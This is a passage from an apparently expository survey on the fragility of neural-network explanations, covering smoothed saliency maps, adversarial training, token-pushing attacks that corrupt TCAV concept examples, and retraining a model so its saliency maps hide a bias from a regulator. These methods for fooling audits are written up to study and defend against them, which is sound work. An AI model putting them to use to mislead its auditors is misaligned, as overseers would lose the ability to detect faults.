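The function $g(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is a small ReLU network. At the input (1.00, 0.99), its output is 1.00 and its gradient is (1, 0), because the output depends only on the larger input. At (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1). Changing each input by 0.01 has shifted all the importance from the first input to the second. The contour where the output is 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), and the two points lie on either side of it.

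Replacing ReLU with softplus smooths the corner. The gradient becomes $(\sigma,\, 1-\sigma)$, where $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-\beta(x_1 - x_2)})$, and now changes gradually as one input overtakes the other.

| Version | Output at both points | Gradient at (1.00, 0.99) | Gradient at (0.99, 1.00) | Change in each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 100$ | 1.003 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) | 0.46 |
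| Softplus, $\beta = 10$ | 1.06 | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.475, 0.525) | 0.05 |
| Softplus, $\beta = 1$ | 1.69 | (0.5025, 0.4975) | (0.4975, 0.5025) | 0.005 |

The bound in Theorem 1 is nearly tight in this example. The largest curvature of the rounded corner is about $0.71\beta$, and the points are 0.014 apart, so for $\beta = 1$ the bound is 0.010. The normalized gradients differ by about 0.010.

Rounding the corner affects only inputs within a few multiples of $1/\beta$ of it. At (3, 0), where the first input is much larger than the second, the gradient with $\beta = 1$ is (0.95, 0.05), close to the exact gradient of (1, 0). A smaller $\beta$ makes the map steadier but less exact over a wider range.

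### Smoothing the explanation

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this into a defence called β-smoothing. They keep the original ReLU network for the prediction, but replace every ReLU with softplus at a small $\beta$ to compute the map. They found that a $\beta$ of about 1 works well. When they lowered $\beta$ on images manipulated by an earlier attack, the false map faded and the original returned for all six explanation methods they tested.

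SmoothGrad, which averages the map over noisy copies of the image, has a similar effect. In the max example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each input puts about 53% of the copies of (1.00, 0.99) on one side of the kink and 47% on the other, so the average gradient is about (0.53, 0.47). For a network with a single ReLU unit, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two defences give exactly the same result if the noise follows a certain bell-shaped distribution, whose width shrinks as $\beta$ grows. The proof doesn't extend to deeper networks, where they observed only that the two kinds of map look alike. β-smoothing takes less compute because it needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50.

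An attacker who knows about the defence can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this and found that maps smoothed by either defence were still much harder to manipulate than unsmoothed ones. The manipulated maps resembled their targets less, and the perturbations were at least as visible as before. For most methods, though, their attacks on β-smoothed maps used fewer and smaller steps than their attacks on the originals, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

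The smoothed map explains a different function from the one that makes the prediction. In the table above, the version with $\beta = 1$ outputs 1.69 instead of 1.00 and divides the importance almost equally, although the deployed network depends only on the first input. The same problem arose in DenseNet-121, a large network. To attack it, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their search at $\beta = 30$ because the softplus map no longer resembled the ReLU map at lower values, yet they recommend a value of about 1 for smoothing.

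Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, call this difference an "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods that explain a smoother substitute for the network. They observe that ReLU networks have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. If a classifier's decision depends on one pixel, a smoothed map may spread that pixel's importance over its neighbours and hide the flaw from the person checking the classifier. The low fidelity that Kiourti and colleagues measured for SmoothGrad is consistent with this loss of detail.

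### Training networks with less curvature

The gap disappears if the deployed network is itself smooth. The bound $\beta C d_g$ suggests two ways to make it smoother, using a smaller $\beta$ in the activation function and using smaller weights, which reduce $C$. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) did both by training networks with softplus and weight decay, and also penalized the size of the Hessian. With stronger penalties, random perturbations changed the maps less.

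Computing the exact Hessian is impractical for images. Even without colour, a 50,000-pixel image gives a Hessian with 2.5 billion entries, and training would need a new one for every image at every step. The 2020 experiments therefore estimated its magnitude. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) included the exact penalty in its comparisons, but only on three tabular datasets, which have far fewer inputs.

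*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) proves a bound closer to what a user needs. It limits the relative change in the gradient between any two nearby inputs, whether or not they have the same output, and it uses ordinary distance rather than distance along a surface. The bound applies to any model with low curvature, however its developer achieved it.

Large gaps between pixel scores can keep a ranking stable, as low curvature can. If two pixels score 0.50 and 0.49, a shift of 0.02 can reverse their order, but it can't if they score 0.80 and 0.20. The training method in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* widens these gaps and doesn't take curvature into account. This protects the order of the pixels, which top-k measures depend on, but the scores can still change.

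### Is the network or the method at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network rather than the gradient map, which they say is "doing what it is supposed to do". On this view, the map accurately reflects a problem in the network.

But the same paper also argues that an explanation has to be robust before anyone can trust it, and that in medicine or finance users often care about the explanation as much as the prediction. A clinician expects the highlighted region to stay the same when the same tissue is scanned again a second later, and doesn't want to know what would happen if each pixel changed by a millionth.

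For the max function, whether the exact or the smoothed gradient predicts better depends on the size and direction of the change. At (1.00, 0.99), the exact gradient gives the second input no weight, so it predicts that changing this input won't affect the output. That is correct if the input rises by 0.005 or falls by 0.05, because the output stays at 1.00. But if the input rises by 0.05, the output rises to 1.04. The smoothed gradient weights the two inputs almost equally, so it predicts a rise of about 0.025, which is too small but in the right direction. If the input falls by 0.05, the smoothed gradient wrongly predicts a fall of about 0.025.

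The two maps describe changes of different sizes, so neither is simply the correct one. If the inputs come from a sensor with an error of 0.05, a gradient that holds only for changes below 0.01 is of little use, and the critics are right to want something steadier. But someone testing whether the network is brittle needs to see the sudden switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which a smoothed map would hide. A single exact map hides it too, because seeing the switch requires comparing maps of neighbouring inputs.

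Dombrowski and colleagues identify the network's large curvature as an important cause of the fragility, but the remedy they tested changes the explanation rather than the network. Training a smoother network is more satisfying in principle, provided that it remains accurate, because it fixes the problem both for those who blame the network and for those who blame the explanation.

### Maps from adversarially trained networks

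Adversarial training was developed to protect predictions. For each training image, it searches for the small perturbation that most increases the network's error, then trains the network on the perturbed image. Researchers soon noticed that the resulting networks also have cleaner-looking gradient maps, in which the object's outline is often visible.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offered an explanation based on linear models. If a classifier decides between two classes by the sign of $w \cdot x$, the smallest perturbation that changes its decision has length

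$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|}$$

For images of a given length, this is larger the more closely $w$ points along the image $x$. Since $w$ is also the gradient, a more robust classifier has a map that looks more like the image. Etmann and colleagues call this similarity "alignment". They tested the idea on ResNet-50 networks that they made robust by penalizing large gradients rather than by adversarial training. Median alignment rose with median robustness, but the two showed no visible correlation across individual ImageNet photographs, which they attribute to the network being far from linear. They also warn against equating alignment with interpretability; a map that merely traced the photograph would be highly aligned.

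*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) made a broader comparison and found that the benefit of adversarial training depends on the explanation method. The study compared normally and adversarially trained versions of five architectures, checking whether the maps highlighted the object, which people had marked with a box. Adversarial training significantly improved the three gradient-based methods but made no significant difference to methods that use late-layer activations or cover up parts of the image. It also reduced accuracy sharply, from 76% to 56% for ResNet-50.

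These box tests assume that a good classifier relies on the main object. Nourelahi and colleagues also ran two tests that don't use boxes, and the results conflicted. Removing the highest-scoring pixels favoured the adversarially trained networks, while adding them to a blank image favoured the normal ones. Both measures correlated strongly with each network's overall confidence, so they may reveal little about the maps.

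The link seems to work in the other direction too. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2020) trained networks to have gradients that matched clear-looking target maps, and the networks became more resistant to attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, the targets came from an adversarially trained network, and the method also kept the gradients small, which itself improves robustness. Smoother targets made with SmoothGrad increased robustness further, so the clarity of the maps may contribute separately.

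Adversarial training makes gradients sparse, meaning that a few pixels have most of the importance, and there is now a partial proof of why. The intuition comes from the dimension argument. A perturbation of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel can change a linear score by as much as $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, so a network that resists such perturbations needs a small $\|w\|_1$. For a weight vector of Euclidean length 1 with 10,000 entries, $\|w\|_1$ is 100 if the entries are equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) extends this to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the width of the network grow and the perturbations shrink at a suitable rate, adversarial training favours classifiers with a low average $\|\nabla f\|_1$ and low complexity over others that are equally accurate.

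The theorem concerns a close variant of adversarial training that matches it only for certain loss functions. It also assumes that training finds the best solution or comes very close. Experiments on deeper networks are consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found that training with even small perturbations made the gradients sparser, with accuracy similar to normal training. As expected from the theory, sparsity didn't increase when they limited the perturbation's overall length instead of the change to each pixel.

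But a sparse map can still be fragile. In the max example, both exact gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are as sparse as possible, and they share no important input. The steady gradient, (0.50, 0.50), isn't sparse at all. Someone looking at one clean map at a time can't tell whether a slightly different image would produce a different but equally clean one.

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured sparsity and steadiness separately. They compared normally and adversarially trained networks on three image datasets, using gradient maps and integrated gradients. Adversarial training made the maps sparser on all three, though only slightly on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The maps also changed less under random noise that didn't change the prediction. However, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on two of the datasets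 and by about 25 on ImageNette.

Adversarial training made the maps worse on another measure, relative output stability. For gradient maps on CIFAR-10, the value rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the explanation can fluctuate even when the network's class scores barely move. But this measure divides the change in the map by the change in the scores. Adversarial training is meant to make the scores change less, so the ratio can rise even if the maps are no less steady.

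Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a block that blurs the activations of an early layer. The blur is part of the deployed network, so it creates no explanation gap. It further reduced the effect of noise on the maps, but on CIFAR-10 the output measure for gradient maps only moved from 2.55 to 2.54. They also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to use each network's map to rate their trust in its classification on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.02 for normal training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur added. The students judged how convincing the maps were, not whether they were correct, and the steadiness tests used random noise instead of an attacker's search.

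## Experiments that corrupt the examples behind a concept vector

An attacker who wants to falsify the saliency maps of a thousand photographs has to perturb all thousand. Attacking a CAV takes less work, because an analyst computes it once, from a few dozen examples, and then uses the same vector to measure the sensitivity of every zebra photograph, and often of other classes too. Corrupting those examples makes all of these measurements wrong.

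Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, call the examples a single point of failure. Concept images often come from a collection that many analysts share, so one corrupted copy could mislead all of them. Everyone who uses a published SAE similarly depends on the text its developers trained it on. The attacker in their scenario can alter the concept images, before or after the analyst collects them, and has a copy of the model or a similar one. Brown and Kvinge imagine that the attacker wants to discredit a sound model. If the colour red appears unimportant to a stop-sign classifier, or blue sky appears important, its owner may stop trusting it. The same attack could hide a real fault from an auditor.

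### Token pushing

Brown and Kvinge refer to each concept image as a token and named their attack token pushing. It perturbs an image so that its activations at one layer move toward a point $\mu$ that the attacker has chosen:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f_l(x_i + \delta) - \mu\|$$

In the untargeted version, $\mu$ is the average activation of 1,000 random photographs. The striped images then resemble random photographs at that layer, so the classifier has little of the concept left to use in separating the two sets. In the targeted version, $\mu$ is the average activation for a different concept, and the CAV shifts toward that concept.

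The search takes 20 steps and changes no pixel by more than 8/255, the limit that many of the saliency attacks used. It only moves activations and never computes a TCAV score, so the same altered images can also mislead other methods that train a linear classifier on activations.

Most of the experiments used InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet, with concept images from a public dataset of textures. To test whether stripes matter to the class "zebra", Brown and Kvinge paired 40 striped images with each of 70 sets of 50 random ImageNet photographs, and computed a CAV and a score for each pairing. They used the version of the score that accounts for the size of the effect. The table shows the zebra scores at four layers, from earlier to later. The last row gives the range over seven attacks, each aimed at a different layer.

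| Striped images | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| After token pushing | 0.17–0.37 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.19–0.35 | 0.18–0.44 |

Each attack targeted one layer but lowered the score at every layer. Targeting mixed3b even lowered the score at mixed3a more (to 0.17) than targeting mixed3a itself did (to 0.29). An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which layer the analyst will examine.

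Brown and Kvinge conclude from the noise row that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attacker. In this table, the evidence for that comes mostly from mixed3b, where noise lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62. At mixed4a and mixed4b, the change was within the reported uncertainty. The effects of noise and attack therefore differ more clearly here than they did for the pixel rankings of saliency maps.

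The attack also reversed comparisons between concepts. With unaltered images, stripes mattered more to the zebra class than dots or zigzags did. After the attack on the striped images, dots appeared far more important than stripes at every layer tested. Zigzags overtook stripes clearly at one layer and slightly at two others.

For the targeted attack, Brown and Kvinge chose concepts unrelated to honeycombs, such as corgis and dumbbells, and pushed the activations of their images toward the average for a "honeycombed" texture. These concepts' scores for the class "honeycomb" rose, which would give an analyst reason to think that the classifier uses corgis to identify honeycombs.

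Other results were less uniform. When they attacked the concept "scaly", its score fell for all the snake classes, but the drop for the green snake was marginal at mixed3b and much larger at mixed4a. They say that success depends on the class, concept and layer.

The altered images also worked on models that the attack had not used. Brown and Kvinge computed the perturbations on InceptionV1, then used the altered striped images as concept examples for MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, and for a vision transformer. They tested three layers of MobileNetV2 and five blocks of the transformer, and the zebra score fell significantly in all of them except the transformer's fourth block. All of these models had been trained on ImageNet, so the attacker needs a similar model but not the analyst's own.

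Visualizing the vector doesn't reliably expose the attack. When Brown and Kvinge applied Kim and colleagues' visual check to corrupted CAVs for three textures, the images had odd colours but still resembled the original concept. They describe this as a small experiment, and they aimed the attack at a later layer than the ones they visualized. Still, an analyst seeing a striped pattern would probably have accepted a vector that no longer properly measured the model's response to stripes.

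In one sense the corrupted CAV is accurate, because it correctly separates the attacked layer's representations of the altered images from those of the other images. The altered images look striped to a person, but the network represents them as something else at that layer. Token pushing works because small perturbations can change a network's hidden activations, which is also how adversarial examples change its predictions. An adversarially trained network might therefore resist token pushing better, though Brown and Kvinge didn't test one.

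### Changing a feature visualization through its concept

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as boats and cats' legs, and an ordinary feature visualization may mix them together. Faceted feature visualization, which Goh and colleagues introduced in 2021, separates them by steering the optimized image toward a concept. For neuron $i$ at layer $l$, it looks for

$$\arg\max_x \; f_{l,i}(x) + v_C \cdot \big(f_l(x) \odot \nabla f_{l,i}(x)\big)$$

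The first term is the neuron's activation, as in an ordinary feature visualization. The second term multiplies two vectors entry by entry ($\odot$), which weights each activation by its effect on the neuron. This term is larger when the weighted activations match the concept's CAV, $v_C$. With a CAV for stripes, the result should show the striped patterns that activate the neuron.

Corrupting the concept images changes $v_C$ and therefore the picture. Brown and Kvinge visualized every channel in four layers of InceptionV1, using clean striped images, a second clean set, and striped images altered by token pushing. They compared the three sets of pictures using a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the activations they produce in another network. The pictures from the two clean sets were 0.26 apart. Those from the attacked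 set were 1.39 from one clean set and 1.34 from the other, about five times as far, although the attack targeted only one of the four layers. In two examples they show, one for stripes and one for dots, the pattern disappears after the attack.

The distance shows that the pictures changed by more than they usually vary between runs, but not that they would convince anyone of something false. An analyst who saw a picture without stripes might just try again. The attack also doesn't affect ordinary feature visualizations, which don't use concept images.

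### The non-concept examples

Brown and Kvinge altered only the concept images and left attacks on the non-concept images to others. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show how much a CAV depends on the non-concept images. They treat the CAV as a random vector, because different examples would produce a different vector, and calculate its average and spread.

The simplest CAV is the difference between the average activation of the concept examples and that of the non-concept examples. If the concept activations have mean $\mu_C$ and covariance $\Sigma_C$, the non-concept activations have mean $\mu_N$ and covariance $\Sigma_N$, and the analyst draws $n_C$ and $n_N$ examples, then

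$$\mathbb{E}[v] = \mu_C - \mu_N, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v) = \frac{\Sigma_C}{n_C} + \frac{\Sigma_N}{n_N}$$

More examples reduce the spread but don't change the average. The non-concept mean affects that average exactly as much as the concept mean does, although analysts usually choose the concept images carefully and use whatever random images are available.

Other ways of computing a CAV have the same dependence. FastCAV uses the vector from the average of all the examples to the average of the concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues show that this vector is exactly half the difference of means when there are equal numbers of concept and non-concept examples. Halving a vector doesn't change the sign of any sensitivity, so the TCAV scores are the same. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large weights, gives approximately the same vector as FastCAV when the penalty is large.

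An example with two dimensions shows how the conclusion can reverse. Suppose that the first coordinate of a layer's activations measures stripes and the second measures greenery, both relative to an average photograph. The striped images have the mean (2, 0) and the random images (0, 0). The gradient of the zebra score is (1, −1), so stripes raise the score and greenery lowers it. Then

$$v = (2,0) - (0,0) = (2,0), \qquad (1,-1)\cdot(2,0) = 2$$

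The sensitivity is positive, and the analyst concludes that stripes count in favour of "zebra". Now replace the random images with indoor scenes that contain little greenery, with a mean of (0, −3), and change nothing else:

$$v = (2,0) - (0,-3) = (2,3), \qquad (1,-1)\cdot(2,3) = -1$$

The striped images are greener than the indoor scenes, so the vector now represents both stripes and greenery. The effect of the greenery outweighs that of the stripes. If every zebra photograph has this gradient, the TCAV score falls from 1 to 0. The sign changes when the second coordinate of the non-concept mean drops below −2.

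Checking the classifier's accuracy would mislead analysts further, because they often take high accuracy as a sign that the network has encoded the concept. If both groups of activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 in each coordinate, the best linear classifier would sort about 69% of the examples correctly in the first case and 82% in the second, where the answer about stripes is reversed. The accuracy is higher in the second case because the two means are further apart.

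The first vector compares striped images with average photographs, and the second compares them with indoor scenes, so neither is simply wrong. The second misleads only readers who think it compares striped images with photographs in general. Kim and colleagues use this dependence on the comparison set deliberately in their relative CAVs, which replace the random images with a competing concept, such as dotted textures.

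Schnoor and colleagues turned this dependence into an attack. The attacker picks an undesired sign for each class, and an optimizer then looks for a vector $w$ that gives that sign as rarely as possible. With $X^{(k)}$ holding the hidden-layer data for class $k$, one row per input, and $s_k$ the sign to avoid, it minimizes

$$\sum_k \#\{\text{positive entries of } s_k X^{(k)} w\}$$

A count changes in whole-number steps, so the optimizer uses a smooth approximation based on a sigmoid. In a demonstration at one layer of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the attack shifts the distributions of the sensitivities under two different choices of signs for three classes.

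Schnoor and colleagues describe this attack as a worst case constructed in latent space, the space of a hidden layer's activations. In that space an attacker can produce any vector $w$ by placing the non-concept mean at $\mu_C - w$. Real photographs can't produce every such mean, since activations after a ReLU, for example, are never negative. Schnoor and colleagues don't construct images that would give the vectors they found, so the attack shows what the formula permits but not what someone could do by adding images to the example set.

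The indoor scenes suggest a more practical attack, which is to choose unaltered photographs that differ from the concept images in a way that helps the attacker. An analyst could make the same kind of choice by accident. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) cites earlier work by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the same concept, learned from different datasets, sometimes produced dissimilar vectors.

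### Significance tests and larger samples

TCAV's standard significance test repeats the analysis with new random images to protect against an unlucky draw of those images. Kim and colleagues report that the test removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important to the zebra class.

Repeating the test with different random sets doesn't protect against token pushing, because the corrupted concept images stay the same in every run. Brown and Kvinge's attack lowered the average zebra score over all 70 random sets. If anything, narrow confidence intervals make the false result look more trustworthy.

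The test also fails if every random set comes from the same unsuitable source. In the example with indoor scenes, suppose the analyst keeps the striped images fixed and draws 50 new indoor scenes for each run. With the standard deviation of 2 used above, the sensitivity varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(4+4)/50} = 0.4$. Its average is −1, which is 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so it is negative in about 99% of runs. The analyst would conclude with great confidence that stripes count against "zebra". Drawing 500 scenes per run would reduce the standard deviation to 0.13 and make the result look even more certain.

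Wenkmann and Garreau (ICML 2026) made these repeated runs more efficient. They hold the concept examples fixed and study what happens as the number of random examples $N$ grows. The variance of the CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, which they confirmed on images, tables, text and combinations of images and text. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, because some inputs have a sensitivity close to zero and a tiny change in the vector flips its sign. An analyst may therefore get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over several runs reduces this variance, so they recommend many runs with a modest number of random examples in each.

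Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree with that advice. They would use all the examples for a single vector and change the score instead. TCAV counts each input as 0 or 1 according to the sign of its sensitivity $S$. They replace this count with $\Phi(S/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $S$ due to sampling and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\tau = 0.4$, a sensitivity of 0.04 counts as 0.54 instead of 1, so a small change in $S$ near zero no longer switches the count between 0 and 1. Under their assumptions, the result is the probability that the concept's true effect on that input is positive.

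Here, "true" means the value the analyst would get with unlimited examples from the same sources. For the indoor scenes, the calculation gives $\Phi(-1/0.4) = 0.006$, a probability of less than 1% that stripes favour "zebra". Both papers deal with sampling error, and neither method would reveal that someone had altered the examples or chosen them badly.

A more relevant test would also replace the concept images, using new ones from a source the attacker can't reach, since redrawing them from the same corrupted collection would not help. If two independently collected sets of striped images gave very different scores for the same class, the analyst would know that something was wrong, though not which set to trust.

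### More robust concept vectors

*Adversarial TCAV* (Soni, Shah and colleagues, 2020), which predates token pushing, proposed a different way to compute the CAV. "Adversarial" refers to perturbations the analyst uses to compute the vector, not to a defence against corrupted examples. She alters each concept and non-concept input slightly so that the network becomes more confident in its prediction, which is meant to move the two groups of activations further apart. She then combines the results of several classifiers into one direction.

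Soni and colleagues tested the vectors by ranking test photographs by their sensitivity to a concept and measuring how many relevant images this retrieved, with 50 random seeds. For the concept "tail" on VGG16, the share of cat images retrieved with ordinary CAVs ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. With the new vectors, it ranged from 62% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. For "fins", the average share of shark images retrieved rose from 18% to 77%.

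These are large improvements in consistency, but they concern the choice of random examples. The paper also includes an adversarial attack, which perturbs the test photographs until the network misclassifies them. The new vectors stayed closer to those photographs than ordinary CAVs did, but the concept images remained clean, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method resists token pushing. The method's perturbations make the two groups easier to separate, which wouldn't necessarily restore the stripes to a corrupted set.

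A second variant of the method removes from the non-concept examples' activations any component in the space spanned by the concept activations. This prevents the two groups from overlapping, but it doesn't make the comparison neutral. In the two-dimensional example, the mean of the indoor scenes, (0, −3), is already at right angles to the mean of the striped images, (2, 0), so the greenery would remain part of the comparison.

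He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, did test their method against token pushing. Their starting point is that a concept can have a high TCAV score at one layer and a low score at another. Their method compresses the CAVs from all layers to a common size, trains a network to align those that represent the same concept, and merges them into one global vector. It then translates the global vector back into each layer's activation space to compute the scores.

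They attacked the concept "dotted" at the GoogLeNet layer mixed5a by pushing the dotted images toward "striped", and measured the scores for the class "zebra".

| Score for "dotted" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV at mixed5a | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| GCAV at mixed5a | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| TCAV, average over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GCAV, average over layers | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The attack had much less effect on GCAV at the layer it targeted. On average, though, the GCAV score still rose by 0.16, from well below the neutral value of 0.5 to slightly above it. GCAV did preserve the order of the concepts better than TCAV. In the same network, real stripes had an average score of 0.78 with TCAV and 0.70 with GCAV. After the attack, dots appeared almost as important as stripes under TCAV but clearly less important under GCAV.

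He and colleagues attribute this to GCAV's use of several layers, which limits the influence of any one of them. That explanation is less convincing because Brown and Kvinge found that token pushing carries over from one layer to others, so several of the vectors that GCAV merges may be corrupted. GCAV's training also penalizes differences between the layers' scores, but scores can agree and still be wrong. The evidence is a single case study of one concept, class and layer. The attack also wasn't designed to defeat GCAV, and an attacker who knew about the defence could perturb the images to move their activations at many layers at once. Dombrowski and colleagues tested smoothed saliency maps against an attack that took the smoothing into account, but He and colleagues report no comparable test.

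*ConEx* (2026), which produces saliency maps from concepts, computes each CAV as a difference of means and describes this as more robust to perturbations than training a classifier. The claim is plausible if only a few examples are bad. Moving the activations of one image out of 40 by a distance of 10 moves the average by only 0.25, whereas a classifier may depend heavily on a few examples near its boundary. But token pushing moves the activations of all the images toward the same point, so their average moves toward it too. *ConEx* takes its non-concept examples from other concepts it has discovered, which makes the comparison more specific, but the CAV still depends on those examples.

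Other work from 2026 concerns concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then use those concepts to choose a class. *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) finds that small changes to the predicted concepts can easily cause misclassification, and that adding terms to the training objective can make the models considerably more robust. In *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026), giving a model a larger vocabulary of concepts didn't consistently make it more robust than a standard classifier. Both papers study attacks that may change the prediction as well as the concepts. Token pushing, by contrast, changes no predictions, so monitoring the model's outputs would not reveal it.

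## Experiments that retrain a model to change its saliency maps

A model's owner can edit the model itself, whereas perturbing photographs or corrupting concept sets leaves it unchanged. A single edit alters the saliency maps of all inputs, including ones the owner has never seen, so an auditor who carefully computes the maps from clean data still gets a false result.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer who finds that his income-prediction model is biased. A regulator can measure the model's accuracy on held-out data, but to judge its fairness, she uses saliency maps to check whether it relies on race or sex. The developer leaves the bias in place and retrains the model until the maps no longer show it. The regulator could detect this by comparing the maps with the original model's, but the developer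 has no reason to give her the original.

### Retraining with a penalty on the map

Heo and colleagues start from a trained network with weights $w_0$ and continue training it on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_C(w) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F(w, w_0)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the network accurate. The second term decreases as the saliency maps get closer to the ones the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Dombrowski and colleagues minimized a similar sum by changing pixels instead of weights.

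Heo and colleagues tried three versions of what they call passive fooling, which makes the maps uninformative. Location fooling trains the network so that its maps highlight the outer frame of every image, one seventh of the width on each side. Top-k and center-mass fooling have the same aims as the 2017 image attacks of those names. Heo and colleagues also tried active fooling, which swaps two explanations. They built composite images that contain both an African elephant and a firetruck, and trained the network until its map for "elephant" resembled the original map for "firetruck" and vice versa.

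They retrained three ImageNet classifiers, VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. The penalty used either layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or Grad-CAM, a coarse heatmap that weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients. The table shows how often passive fooling succeeded on 10,000 validation images not used in the retraining. Each cell gives the success rate for the kind of map used in the penalty, then the rate for the other kind.

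| Edit, and map in the penalty | VGG19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, LRP | 88% / 1% | 83% / 42% | 27% / 36% |
| Location, Grad-CAM | 89% / 6% | 97% / 1% | 82% / 0% |
| Top-k, LRP | 96% / 32% | 62% / 46% | 54% / 62% |
| Top-k, Grad-CAM | 96% / 31% | 100% / 5% | 98% / 2% |
| Center-mass, LRP | 100% / 50% | 63% / 66% | 52% / 67% |
| Center-mass, Grad-CAM | 81% / 66% | 67% / 1% | 73% / 22% |

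Edits aimed at Grad-CAM usually left LRP maps intact, fooling them at most 6% of the time in six of nine cases. Edits aimed at LRP carried over to Grad-CAM far more often, and on DenseNet-121 they fooled Grad-CAM more often than they fooled LRP itself. An auditor who computes both maps would catch some of these edits but not all. The rates depend on thresholds for "success" that Heo and colleagues chose by looking at example maps.

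Active fooling was less reliable. On 200 held-out composites, it swapped VGG19's LRP maps about 95% of the time and also swapped that network's Grad-CAM maps. When the penalty used Grad-CAM, the method succeeded on ResNet-50 for 76% of the elephant maps and 88% of the firetruck maps. It almost never worked on DenseNet-121.

Heo and colleagues report that the retraining lowers top-1 accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Across all the edits, the drop ranges from 0.2 points to 3.1 points, the largest being for ResNet-50, which fell from 76.1% to 73.0%. A regulator who has never seen the original network would hardly notice. But two networks with equal accuracy can still behave differently, because they may be right about different images. The retraining could have changed what the network relies on, in which case a changed map would be correct.

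To test this, they removed pixels from images in order of importance and measured how fast the class score fell. For a DenseNet-121 with top-k fooling, removing pixels in the original map's order lowered the score about equally fast in the edited and the original network. Using the false map's order lowered it more slowly than using a random order. At least in this case, the edited network still relied on roughly the same parts of the image as before.

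Adding noise to the weights did not undo the fooling or distinguish edited networks from unedited ones. Adversarial training gave no protection either, since Heo and colleagues could edit an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and keep its robustness. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, and VGG19 lost about 10% of top-5 accuracy before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly false.

### Directions that the data leave free

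Heo and colleagues showed that such edits exist but explained them only with a sketch of two decision boundaries that classify the same data equally well but have different gradients. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) supplied a theory of why they are possible. Almost any random setting of an image's pixels looks like static, and real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow. The inputs that occur in practice therefore form a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible inputs. Training determines the model's outputs on that surface but does little to constrain them just off it.

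Suppose that a model has two inputs and that $x_2 = 0$ in all the data. Compare two models:

$$g(x) = x_1, \qquad \tilde g(x) = x_1 + 100\,x_2$$

At the data point (3, 0), $g$ and $\tilde g$ both give 3, and at (−1, 0) both give −1. No test on real data can tell them apart. Yet the gradient of $g$ is (1, 0) and that of $\tilde g$ is (1, 100), so a gradient map of $\tilde g$ assigns 99% of the importance to an input that never varies in the data. Off the data, the models' outputs differ greatly. At (3, 0.1), for example, $g$ gives 3 and $\tilde g$ gives 13.

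Gradient times input removes the false score here because it multiplies by $x_2 = 0$. The false score remains if the unused input is 1 instead. For example, the model $x_1 + 100(x_2 - 1)$ also gives 3 at (3, 1), but its gradient-times-input scores are (3, 100).

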